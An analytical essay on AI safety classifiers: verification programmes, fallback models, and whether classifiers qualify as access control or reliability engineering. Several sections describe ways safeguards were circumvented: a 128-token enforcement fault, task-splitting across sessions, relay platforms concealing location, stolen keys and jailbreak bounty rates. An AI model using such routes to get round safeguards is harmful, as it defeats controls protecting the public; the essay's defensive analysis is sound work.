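Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for professional biologists. When Anthropic announced the program in June, it planned to enrol a small number of researchers from different kinds of life science organisations and give them Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September the plan had changed. Participants get Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research and development, and all other safeguards stay on. A verified vaccine researcher can therefore ask about virology, but a request to write malware should still trigger the cyber classifiers.

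The programme started slowly. Anthropic said in late August that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. It was also offering academics a discounted plan at the time, which required the head of a laboratory to verify their position. That check didn't loosen any safeguards, and biologists and chemists on the plan still had to use Opus models. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and *claude fable 5.1 · claude mythos 5.1*, a guide by the life sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes the verification programme as invite-only. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life science researchers to apply.

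A parallel program for security professionals, the Cyber Verification Program, first offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive work, and now also covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's Claude Security product is a more limited alternative that uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but cannot give it arbitrary tasks.

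Verified users also accept monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for attacks spread over many requests. For companies that can't share confidential research on those terms, Anthropic is introducing a system that stores prompts and answers on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated checks there. If a person needs to review the material, the customer's staff do so by default. This protects trade secrets, but it means that customers may be reviewing their own conduct.

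OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives selected institutions access to a less restricted version of its services. The institutions must already have a service agreement with OpenAI. Before granting access, OpenAI considers how an institution governs its research, including its biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

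Verifying institutions makes sense because an institution can supervise its staff, secure its accounts and lose its access if something goes wrong. But it favours established ones. A student, a small start-up or a university without a contract may have an equally good reason to ask about a virus but no practical way to prove it. A US-only programme also excludes a vaccine laboratory in Kenya or Germany, whatever its record. Verification can't rule out misuse either, since an employee of an approved laboratory could have bad intentions or let someone else use the account.

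### Fallback compared with refusal

Fallback is usually better than refusal for a person whose harmless question triggers a classifier. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until Fable replaced it, can explain well what a protein is. Anthropic calls a fallback answer "a far better experience" than a refusal, and that is hard to dispute for simple questions.

Fallback also lets a developer tolerate more false positives. Suppose a user loses ten minutes to a refusal, because she has to rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and two minutes to a fallback. A developer using fallback could then flag five times as many harmless requests for the same total loss of time. That makes a wide safety margin practical, but it may also weaken the incentive to make the classifier more precise. Anthropic launched a general-purpose model that rerouted almost every biology question to a weaker model, which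 it could hardly have done if the model had refused those questions instead.

Test scores partly show what users lose. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two differ only in their safeguards, so apart from chance, the gap comes from tasks on which a classifier intervened. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The average losses are small, but they fall entirely on the affected tasks. On one computer-use test, Fable 5.1 received a zero for every task in which the safeguards intervened, because no other model completed the task.

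A weaker answer is harder to notice than a refusal because it looks complete, even though it may contain a mistake the stronger model wouldn't have made. The notice in a chat window deals with much of this problem, but it helps less with automated work. If a company has Fable summarise 500 research papers overnight and Opus handles 40 of them, the summaries will look uniform unless the company's software records which model wrote each one. IntuitionLabs advises research teams to log the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis that an important decision depends on.

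Customers can choose a refusal instead of the switch, but they can't decide which requests trigger a classifier. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. When Anthropic updates a classifier, the same prompt can start going to a different model, as Lee found with his question about protein. A scientist who repeats an experiment unchanged after such an update may get a different result.

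Refusal is more secure than fallback because a fallback still gives the attacker an answer. Fallback protects against misuse only if the weaker model can't provide dangerous help or has its own classifiers to block it. The first condition becomes harder to meet as the weaker models improve. According to Anthropic's figures, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6% on a protein design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users just weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 also scored higher at rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, with 81.3% compared with 78.3%.

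Anthropic already relies on the second condition for some cyber requests. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, and exchanges they flag as cybersecurity risks fall back to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from The Batch. In Anthropic's September tests, Opus 4.8 also took over the cyber tasks that Fable 5.1 couldn't complete, while Opus 5 took over the biology tasks. As Opus models become more capable, Anthropic will have to extend their classifiers, send more requests to older models or refuse them.

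## Does a safeguard classifier count as access control?

Access control is the branch of computer security that governs who may do what with a resource. The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US standards institute NIST, breaks it into a few parts. A subject, usually a person or a program working for one, asks to perform an operation on an object, such as a file, an application or a service. A policy states which subjects may perform which operations. An access control mechanism receives the request, decides whether the policy allows it, and enforces the decision.

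The table applies these terms to a hospital's records and to a safeguard classifier.

| Part | Hospital records | Safeguard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A nurse | The account that sends the prompt |
| Object | A patient's file | The guarded model, or the knowledge it can supply |
| Operation | Read the file | Get an answer to this prompt |
| Policy | Cardiology nurses may read heart patients' files | The usage policy or constitution |
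| Decision | Check the nurse's job and the file's label | Score the text and compare it with the threshold |
| Enforcement | Open the file or keep it closed | Send the answer or stop it |

The classifier has an entry in every row, but some of the entries fit badly. Its policy usually doesn't mention the subject, its decision is an estimate, and the object isn't obvious.

Anthropic's own usage varies. Its February 2026 risk report lists "real-time classifier guards" and "access controls" as separate measures, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) counts attempts to evade classifiers among the ways users get around Anthropic's access controls.

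### Anderson's three requirements

The classic standard for an access control mechanism comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, found that the systems of the time gave some protection against accidents but almost none against a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who tries to access more than the account allows. An attacker with a chatbot subscription is much like this user.

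Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, a component that compares everything a program tries to use with what its user is authorised to use. It has three requirements:

- The system must invoke it every time.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, which Anderson equates with being able to prove it correct.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the first requirement complete mediation, meaning that every access to every object must be checked. Classifiers in the request path can come close to this. The first stage of Anthropic's cascade reads every exchange, and the exchange classifier rechecks the conversation with each new batch of tokens. The rechecking fits the paper's advice to be sceptical of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval. Microsoft's general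 content filter does worse because it lets requests through when it is down or too slow.

Classifiers on a developer's own servers mostly meet the second requirement, since users can't change the weights or the threshold. However, a classifier's input is a prompt that the user wrote and an answer that the prompt helped to shape, whereas Anderson's monitor uses a record of authorisations that ordinary users can't edit. An attacker can therefore control much of the evidence a classifier uses without altering the classifier.

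### The 128-token fault

During the bounty programme for its prototype classifiers, Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to the deployment software. After the output classifier had flagged an answer, the software could still send up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 English words.

NIST distinguishes a policy decision point, which makes the decision, from a policy enforcement point, which carries it out. Here the decision was right but was enforced late. A test of the classifier alone would have recorded a success, because the score crossed the threshold. Complete mediation still failed, because the user received the text after the decision to withhold it.

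Anthropic did not count this attack as a success. That is fair for measuring how well a trained classifier recognises harmful answers. But if the question is whether the system controlled access, the attack succeeded, and the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is true only if the fault is excluded. Anthropic concluded that red-teaming has to cover the deployment software as well as the classifiers.

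Streaming causes a milder version of this problem in normal operation. A reference monitor checks a request before granting it, but a streaming classifier releases each token while it is still estimating whether the full answer will be harmful. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, about 1% had already produced harmful text by the time the classifier's score crossed the threshold. Holding back the answer until the check is complete would restore the usual order, but users would wait longer for the first words.

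### Whether anyone can verify a learned boundary

Anderson thought that operating systems of 100,000 or more instructions were practically impossible to validate, so he wanted to confine the security functions to a small part of the system. Llama Guard has 7 billion weights, far too many to inspect that way. An activation probe for Gemma 3 27B would need only about 188,000 weights.

The main obstacle, more than size, is that no formal definition exists of which texts a probe should flag. A mathematician could prove that the probe does its arithmetic correctly, but not that it flags the right texts. Anderson wanted a formal model of what "secure" means, so that people could prove things about the mechanism by comparing it with the model. People can write "this user may read this file" formally, but nobody has managed to do so for "don't help with biological weapons", so much depends on the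 judgement of whoever labels the examples.

The enforcement software is a better candidate for proof than the classifier. It must compare a score with a threshold, stop the stream when the score is too high, and leave no other path to the user. These requirements are exact, and the code is short compared with a language model. The 128-token fault was also in this software, so a developer could try to prove it correct and rely on testing for the classifier.

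Testing can't fully replace proof. Saltzer and Schroeder call security a negative requirement because the designer has to show that no unauthorised use is possible, even by routes nobody has thought of. Flaws can also survive for a long time because ordinary users don't look for them. Anderson adds that attackers had broken into systems whose owners called them secure because every known bug had been fixed, and that patching tended to hide the ways in without removing the underlying weakness. Retraining a classifier on each new jailbreak resembles this patching, but it can do more than a normal patch. In Anthropic's tests, training on variations of old attacks also stopped most of the later ones.

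A classifier therefore isn't a reference monitor, but many ordinary access controls aren't either. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that tests on many general-purpose systems had all found ways to reach unauthorised information. They offered their principles as warnings instead of absolute rules, because nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws. The file permissions on those systems were still access control, though poor.

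Saltzer and Schroeder do exclude features that can only prevent mistakes. They argue that such features provide no security, even if they make it likely that any breach was deliberate. This exclusion doesn't apply to safeguard classifiers, because developers build them to stop deliberate attempts to break usage policies and pay people to attack the classifiers.

### Access by default

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is fail-safe defaults: a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They reasoned that a mistake in a rule that grants access usually shuts out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that excludes people lets someone in, possibly without anyone noticing.

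Most safeguard classifiers work by exclusion, letting text pass unless its score is above a threshold. An attack unlike anything in the training data may therefore pass because nothing about it raised the score. The errors also fit the pattern Saltzer and Schroeder predicted, since developers hear about false refusals much sooner than about missed attacks.

A constitution's list of permitted content doesn't make a classifier refuse by default. The list supplies harmless training examples, but the system doesn't check whether each request fits a permitted category. A developer could build a classifier that did, but it would refuse many harmless requests. Unlike a hospital, which can list the few people who need a file, a developer can't list every harmless question that people might ask a general-purpose chatbot. At launch, Claude Fable 5 came close to refusing by default, for biology alone,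 and even a question about what protein is got caught.

Developers can still use safe defaults in narrower cases. For example, Anthropic's 2025 input classifier flags garbled conversations and private codes because the system can't determine whether the content is harmful.

Anthropic also departs from the principle of open design, under which a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Its 2025 paper describes the overall method but omits some details to protect the system. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend keeping only a key or password secret, since it's easy to replace after a leak. A classifier has no comparable key. Someone with a copy of its weights could test attacks on it privately until one worked, and the developer would then have to retrain it.

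### Judging the text instead of the person

One objection to calling a classifier access control is that its score doesn't depend on who the user is. A student and a criminal who send the same question about malware get the same score. Traditional access control starts from the user's identity, and often checks it against a list of the people who may open each file.

The definition doesn't require identity, however. In attribute-based access control, which NIST's guide covers, the rule can use any characteristic of the subject, the object, the operation or the circumstances, such as the time of day. NIST states that such a system can work without identification information. The guide also allows automated scanning tools to label objects, and access decisions to take into account measures of confidence in those labels. A classifier's score could serve as such a label.

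Access rules that depend on a record's content are older still. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a salary file in which a user may see only salaries under $15,000. That rule is exact, and the record exists before anyone asks for it. An output classifier, by contrast, has to judge an answer while the guarded model is still writing it, using a rule that people can interpret differently.

Some classifiers also look for signs of who is asking. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic said it had updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. This weakens the claim that classifiers assess only content, but they still can't verify identity, so they may mistake a security tester paid to imitate criminals for a real one.

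### An estimate instead of a rule

Even a password involves chance, which weakens a second objection, that access control applies a rule while a classifier makes a statistical guess. Saltzer and Schroeder calculate that a four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. That might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second would finish in less than half a second. They compare the effort an attack takes with the attacker's resources, and call that effort the work factor. Anthropic estimates the same quantity when it reports how many hours a universal jailbreak takes.

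Biometric locks resemble safeguard classifiers. A fingerprint reader scores how similar a new print is to a stored one and opens the lock if the score passes a threshold. Manufacturers publish how often the reader admits strangers (the false-accept rate) and rejects owners (the false-reject rate). Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, as it does for a classifier. A fingerprint reader still counts as access control despite these errors, so an error rate alone can't disqualify a safeguard classifier.

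The comparison fails because a fingerprint reader's uncertainty is only about whether someone is who they claim to be. Checking this is authentication, which NIST treats as a separate step from access control. Once the reader has matched the print, an exact rule lets the owner in. With a safeguard classifier, the estimate itself decides whether the policy permits the request, and no exact rule stands behind it.

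A fingerprint lock's errors can be checked against a fact that doesn't depend on the lockmaker's opinion, namely whether the finger belongs to the owner. A classifier's published error rates measure agreement with the labels on its test examples. Those labels depend on the policy and on the people or models that apply it, for example when they decide whether an answer gives too much help with a weapon, and they may be wrong.

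Attackers can also search for a classifier's mistakes far more easily. Suppose that a lock accepts one stranger in 10,000 and allows five tries. Even if each try were independent, a stranger would have a 0.05% chance of getting in, and the real chance is lower because the finger hardly changes between tries. Now suppose that a classifier misses one attack in 100. Someone who tries 100 independent wordings has a chance of

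$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

of getting at least one through. The successful wording may then work again, and for other people. A forged fingerprint opens only its owner's locks, while a universal jailbreak works from any account until the developer repairs the system.

### What the classifier protects

The third objection is that dangerous knowledge isn't an object that anyone can lock up. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a guard who checks people at the door. Their picture depends on dividing stored information into separate parts, and knowledge about pathogens doesn't divide that way. Much of it is already in libraries, one fact can take many forms, and the same laboratory step may serve a vaccine or a weapon.

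It makes more sense to treat the guarded model as the object. NIST counts services and applications as objects, and a model on a company's servers is a service with a clear owner. The classifier then controls whether a user can get a certain kind of help from that model, regardless of what the user could learn elsewhere.

One of Anthropic's cases shows this kind of control. A researcher in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve spent several weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude, exchanging thousands of messages. Anthropic says its classifiers blocked the high-risk work on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were less capable and had weaker safeguards. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers controlled which model supplied biological knowledge to the researcher, but didn't withhold the knowledge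 itself.

Treating the model as the object doesn't solve the problem of harmless-looking parts. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that people can infer protected data from permitted questions. Suppose a user of the salary file can't see any salary above $15,000 but can ask for averages. If ten employees average $14,000 and nine of them average $13,000, the tenth earns 10 × 14,000 − 9 × 13,000 = $23,000. The user has learned a protected salary from two permitted questions.

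Attackers on AI systems similarly split up tasks. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because it divided the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can apply its rule correctly to each part and still fail to detect the overall project. A more accurate classifier wouldn't remove this limit, which applies to content-based access control in general.

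### Spam filters and intrusion detection

Scoring and blocking text doesn't seem to be enough to make a system access control, because spam filters do both and people rarely describe them that way. Spam filters use much the same method as safeguard classifiers, including a threshold, and also face opponents who keep changing their wording. But a spam filter works for the recipient, who can look in the junk folder and overrule it, which is probably why people rarely call it access control. A safeguard classifier enforces the developer's rules against the user, who can't release a blocked answer.

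An intrusion detection system watches a network for signs of attack and alerts the staff, who decide what to do. Anderson's plan treats security surveillance as separate work from the reference monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise distinguish preventing a breach from reliably recording one. They doubt that records can replace prevention, because a clever attacker might erase them. Recording works better for a company that hosts its own model, if its contracts let it keep the content, because it can keep the logs out of users' reach.

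The same classifier can be a detector or an access control, depending on whether its output can stop an answer. In December 2025, Anthropic's newest system scored live traffic in the background without stopping any answers, so it was a detector. It would control access if it were connected to the software that stops the stream, even with the same weights and threshold. The offline monitors that look for missed attacks are closer to intrusion detection, even when they use more capable models than the live classifiers.

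### The grant proposal

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The application proposed changing the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. The work could help people design vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.

The classifier had blocked every exchange linked to these requests, but Anthropic investigated further, partly because the application placed the work at a military research institute. It found that the requests would normally have come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide its location and used a service that kept no record of the content. Its developers built a fallback that sent a competitor's model any requests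 Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* notes that the company doesn't allege that the researchers intended harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic closed the accounts because of the combination of sensitive research and attempts to conceal it.

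The proposal's content was enough for the classifier to block an answer, but it didn't determine who should have access to Claude. A vaccine group in a supported country could have sent the same text and been blocked too, presumably without losing its account. The bans also don't show that Anthropic judged the research illegitimate, because using Claude from an unsupported region breaks its rules whatever the subject, and that alone could have justified a ban.

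The controls on accounts and location worked no better than the classifier. The operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Claude also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. That description may have been accurate, or the researchers may have chosen it to attract less attention. A classifier that processes only the text can't reliably distinguish between the two.

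In another case, one account turned out to be relaying requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Even a system that checked the account before every answer would have checked the reseller instead of the scientist who made the request.

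Two other researchers worked on toxins largely without interference. Anthropic says this was by design, because its classifier is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these projects involved new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. It concludes that in such fields a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that only programmes for trusted users can offer the most advanced biological capabilities safely. Anthropic chose these cases and withheld the names, so outsiders can't check its account. It also runs a programme of the kind it recommends. But its argument doesn't depend on the details of these cases, because a legitimate researcher and an attacker can send identical text.

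### A classifier alone and with verified identity

A classifier can enforce a policy by itself only if the policy treats all users alike. The table gives a simplified policy for biology.

| Content | Unverified user | Verified biologist |
|---|---|---|
| School biology | Allow | Allow |
| Professional virology | Refuse or use a weaker model | Allow |
| Help with making a weapon | Refuse | Refuse |

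The user's identity makes no difference in the first and last rows, so a classifier can apply those rules on its own. It is then reasonable to call the classifier content-based access control, because it decides whether a user gets a service and the surrounding software enforces that decision. It is a weak kind of access control, since it allows requests by default and nobody can prove that its boundary is in the right place.

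The middle row requires information that the classifier doesn't have. Suppose that 1,000 virology requests arrive, two of them from attackers, and that the classifier recognises the subject perfectly. By itself, it must either stop all 1,000, including 998 legitimate ones, or allow them all. If verified researchers sent 900 of the legitimate requests, a system that also checks identity can allow those 900 and stop only the other 100. This still stops both attackers and reduces the false refusals from 998 to 98, with no change to the classifier.

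The combined system fits NIST's definition much better. Verification supplies an attribute of the subject, the classifier supplies an attribute of the content, and an exact rule connects the two. As with the fingerprint reader, the classifier's estimate is an input to the rule instead of a replacement for it. The classifier's task is also easier, because it has to recognise virology but no longer has to infer the virologist's intent.

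However, the combined system depends on knowing who sent each request. If one of the two attackers in the example borrows a verified researcher's account, the attacker's request goes through even though the classifier labelled it correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and a check at enrolment can't provide that. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, attackers used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Anthropic therefore wants developers to keep some data on how verified users behave, which would let them notice when someone else starts using an approved account.

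## Does it count as reliability engineering?

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its required function, under stated conditions, for a stated time. A pump might have a 99% chance of running for 1,000 hours in clean, cool water, but nobody could infer from that how long it would last in seawater. If failures arrive at a steady average rate λ, the probability of getting through a time t without one is

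$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The reliability of a system that acts only on certain occasions should be measured per occasion, not per hour. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, give the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which engineers can rate by the probability that it fails when it has to act. A safeguard classifier similarly has to act on each attack, but it also has to let each harmless request through, so it can fail in two ways. For false refusals, the counterpart of $R(t)$ is $(1-p)^n$, the probability that a user makes $n$ harmless requests without a refusal when the false-positive rate is $p$ and the mistakes are independent.

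The definition fits classifiers well except for the words "under stated conditions", because attackers choose the conditions.

### What developers borrow

Classifier developers already use many methods from reliability engineering. Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities per query is a failure rate, and its background run on live traffic in December 2025 was one stage of a gradual roll-out. Anthropic also recommends regression tests, which check whether a new version has become weaker against one type of jailbreak even if it does better overall.

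The Swiss cheese comparison comes from the study of accidents, and Anthropic takes it from *Human Error*, a 1990 book by the psychologist James Reason. Three layers that each miss a tenth of attacks would together miss one in 1,000, but only if they failed independently of each other.

Layers therefore help most when their weaknesses differ. Littlewood and colleagues cite 1980s research on systems that run several separately developed versions of a program in case one fails. To apply this to classifiers, suppose that two each miss 10% of attacks on average. The table gives the share of attacks that gets past both.

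| Which attacks are hard to detect | Share that both classifiers miss |
|---|---|
| The same half is hard for both (each misses 18% of it and 2% of the rest) | 1.64% |
| All attacks are equally hard | 1.00% |
| The half that is hard for one is easy for the other | 0.36% |

Training two classifiers separately probably won't get the figure down to 1%, because some attacks are hard for almost any classifier. Two classifiers deliberately designed to differ can in principle do better than 1%. Anthropic's pairing of an activation probe with an external classifier is a step toward this, but its data show only that the two agree less than two external classifiers do, not that each is strong where the other is weak.

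### Attackers choose the inputs

A reliability figure depends on an operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in normal use. Testers draw inputs from the profile, count the failures, and expect a similar failure rate after release. The test rate stops being a good prediction when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of the attacks in a test set. Someone who picked attacks from the set at random would fail 99% of the time, but a real attacker searches for the attacks that the classifier misses and then uses only those.

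Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure security the same way as reliability, but they concede much of this objection. Attackers abandon approaches that fail and invent ones nobody had imagined, so security never has a fixed operational profile. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, for example, several famous jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers were absent from the successful reports. Participants did better by rewording questions and exploiting the grading. A developer who had tested only the famous jailbreaks would have had a poor idea of which attacks to expect.

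Breaches also tend to come in clusters, because an attacker who has broken in once can often do it again with almost no effort, and can tell other people how. By contrast, if a program crashes on one random input in a million, the next crash is likely to come many inputs later, even if nobody fixes the bug.

Missed attacks also tend to stay hidden, so a classifier's operator can go a long time without a known failure and still not know the failure rate.

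### Measuring effort instead of time

Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring how much effort an attacker spends before getting in. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so its hours of operation reveal little about its security. Effort can include time, money, skill, and practice on other systems. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, the counterpart of the reliability function is

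$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

and the hazard rate, which is the chance of a breach per unit of further effort when there has been none so far, is

$$h(e) = \frac{f(e)}{R(e)}$$

where $f$ is the probability density of $E$. If the hazard rate is constant, the pump's formula applies again, with effort in place of time.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that the hazard is constant. Attackers try their best ideas first, which makes the hazard fall as they use them up, but they also learn about the system, which makes it rise. These effects might roughly cancel out, or $R(e)$ might level off above zero, meaning that some attackers would never get in, however much effort they made.

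To find out, Littlewood and colleagues suggested having "tame" attackers try to break into a real system. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment of this kind, in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers recorded their activity. Its hypothesis is that attackers go through a learning phase, a phase of standard attacks, and a phase in which they invent new ones. Few breaches would occur in the learning phase. If that is right, a test in which most people give up early will make a system look safer than it is.

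AI bounties are much larger versions of these experiments, but the published figures measure effort in ways that are easy to confuse. Attackers who found a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, which leaves out the time of those who found none. If ten people work for 30 hours each and one finds a vulnerability, the average discovery time is 30 hours, but the group has worked 300 hours per vulnerability.

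For the newest system, which combines a probe and a classifier, the successful attacker took 30 hours, and all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736. The total is closer to what the developer wants to know than one attacker's time. If the hazard rate is constant, finding one vulnerability in 1,736 hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours per vulnerability.

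Even that wide range depends on treating many short attempts as equivalent to one long one. Littlewood and colleagues call the assumption behind this "very naïve". Someone who works on one system full-time for a year may learn things that a crowd of part-time participants never would.

Effort also depends on the reward. For its later bounties, Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and added 5% for each answer that contained at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give. Those incentives are sensible, but a state weapons programme would value success at far more than the top prize of $35,000, so the bounties show only what people will do for that sum.

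### Counting attackers among the faults

Another way to answer the objection is to consider a broader field than reliability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats reliability as one part of dependability, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Its list of faults includes malicious ones as well as cosmic rays, worn hardware and programming mistakes.

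In the terms used by Avižienis and colleagues, a jailbreak is an external fault, which usually causes a failure only if the system already has a vulnerability, such as a kind of disguise the classifier never learned to recognise. They see an obvious similarity between an intrusion attempt and physical interference that gets through because of poor shielding. Engineers still call their work reliability engineering when the surroundings are harsh.

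This makes safeguard classifiers part of dependability engineering, but largely by definition. Listing attackers among the faults doesn't help predict how often they will succeed, and Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers hadn't yet agreed on how to measure dependability and security. They define reliability more narrowly than dependability, as continuity of correct service, and keep it separate from confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. A jailbreak that obtains weapons advice looks more like a breach of confidentiality than a loss of reliability, since the chatbot may run normally throughout.

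### One vulnerability in 198,000 queries

The effort measure is more useful because developers can try to estimate it. Anthropic's main robustness figures use the number of queries as a rough substitute for effort. The table adds 95% intervals, calculated by treating vulnerabilities as rare, independent events (a Poisson distribution).

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
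|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The newest system has the lowest rate of the four, and Anthropic describes it as the most robust, but its interval covers most of the oldest system's interval.

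Two intervals can overlap even when the underlying rates differ, so a direct comparison is fairer. The oldest and newest systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the newest received 22.2% of their combined queries. If both had the same true rate, the chance that the newest would account for no more than one of the 14 is

$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

Luck alone would produce a result this favourable about one time in seven. If twice as much testing had found vulnerabilities at the same rate, two in 396,000 queries, that chance would have fallen to about 5%.

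The evidence is somewhat better for the three later systems as a group. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 4.5%. This gives some support to the idea that reading the whole exchange makes a system harder to break, but very little basis for ranking the three against each other.

Even these figures may understate the uncertainty. The bounty rules, the guarded models and half of the questions changed between tests, and no interval accounts for those changes. The calculation also treats each vulnerability as a separate discovery. If several of the 13 came from one person or one technique, the true uncertainty is larger.

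More testing would narrow the intervals, but very low failure rates are hard to measure in any field. Littlewood and colleagues noted that attempts to evaluate ultra-high reliability in software had been notably unsuccessful, and recommended starting with systems of modest security, where researchers could observe enough breaches to study. Developers want classifiers against biological weapons to fail so rarely that a bounty will produce almost no data.

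### When the steps succeed together

Rates per query also don't show how much a safeguard reduces the danger. To illustrate this, Anthropic modelled a scientific process in which all $N$ steps have to work. It assumed that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, and 50% of the time with half that detail. The most successful participant in the 2025 bounty got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so Anthropic gave the attacker a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half detail.

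The chance that all ten answers in a ten-step process are fully detailed is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The attacker doesn't need that, however, because a partial answer may be enough. The chance of completing a single step is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

and the chance of completing all ten is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. Without safeguards it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The classifiers therefore cut the attacker's chance of success roughly eightfold, much less than the 0.6% might suggest. The benefit grows with the number of steps, and for 50 steps Anthropic reports a median reduction of about 100,000 times.

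These results depend on the steps being independent, but a universal jailbreak violates that assumption. Suppose instead that 60% of attackers have a jailbreak that gives full detail on every question, and the other 40% get half detail on every question. The chance of a detailed answer at any one step is still 60%.

| | No classifiers | Steps independent | Steps succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
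| All ten answers fully detailed | 100% | 0.6% | 60% |
| Ten-step process completed | 60% | 7% | 36% |
| 50-step process completed | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 4.6% |

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. A second backup generator adds little protection to a factory if one flood can disable both. In the 50-step process, even a small chance of a common cause matters more than everything else. If only 1% of attackers had a universal jailbreak and the rest faced independent steps, the overall chance of success would be about 0.08%, several hundred times the figure in the middle column.

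Anthropic presents the model as an illustration and lists its simplifications. One is that it ignores novices' ability to ask again when something goes wrong. If they could recognise each failed step and retry it once, with the same odds, the chance of completing ten steps would rise from 7% to 58% with classifiers, and from 60% to 98% without them. Classifiers would then reduce the chance of success by a factor of less than two, instead of eight, although the extra questions would give the developer more opportunities to notice the attacker.

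The model therefore supports concentrating on universal jailbreaks, but it gives little reason to trust any particular estimate of the risk. A developer would need to know how often an attacker has a working universal jailbreak to estimate the risk reliably, and the bounties provide only a handful of cases to judge that from.

### Failures without an attacker

False refusals fit the definition of reliability much better. The student who asked about malware wasn't trying to trigger the classifier, and she won't adapt her requests to trigger it more often. Harmless requests have something close to a stable operational profile, so a developer can sample them, count the mistakes and expect a similar rate next month. Littlewood and colleagues likewise regard accidental security breaches as the easiest kind to model, because ordinary reliability methods work for them.

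There is also far more data on flags than on vulnerabilities. A flag rate of 0.05% on 10 million exchanges produces 5,000 flags. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval extends only about 3% either side of the measured rate. For vulnerabilities in Anthropic's newest system, the top of the interval is about 220 times the bottom.

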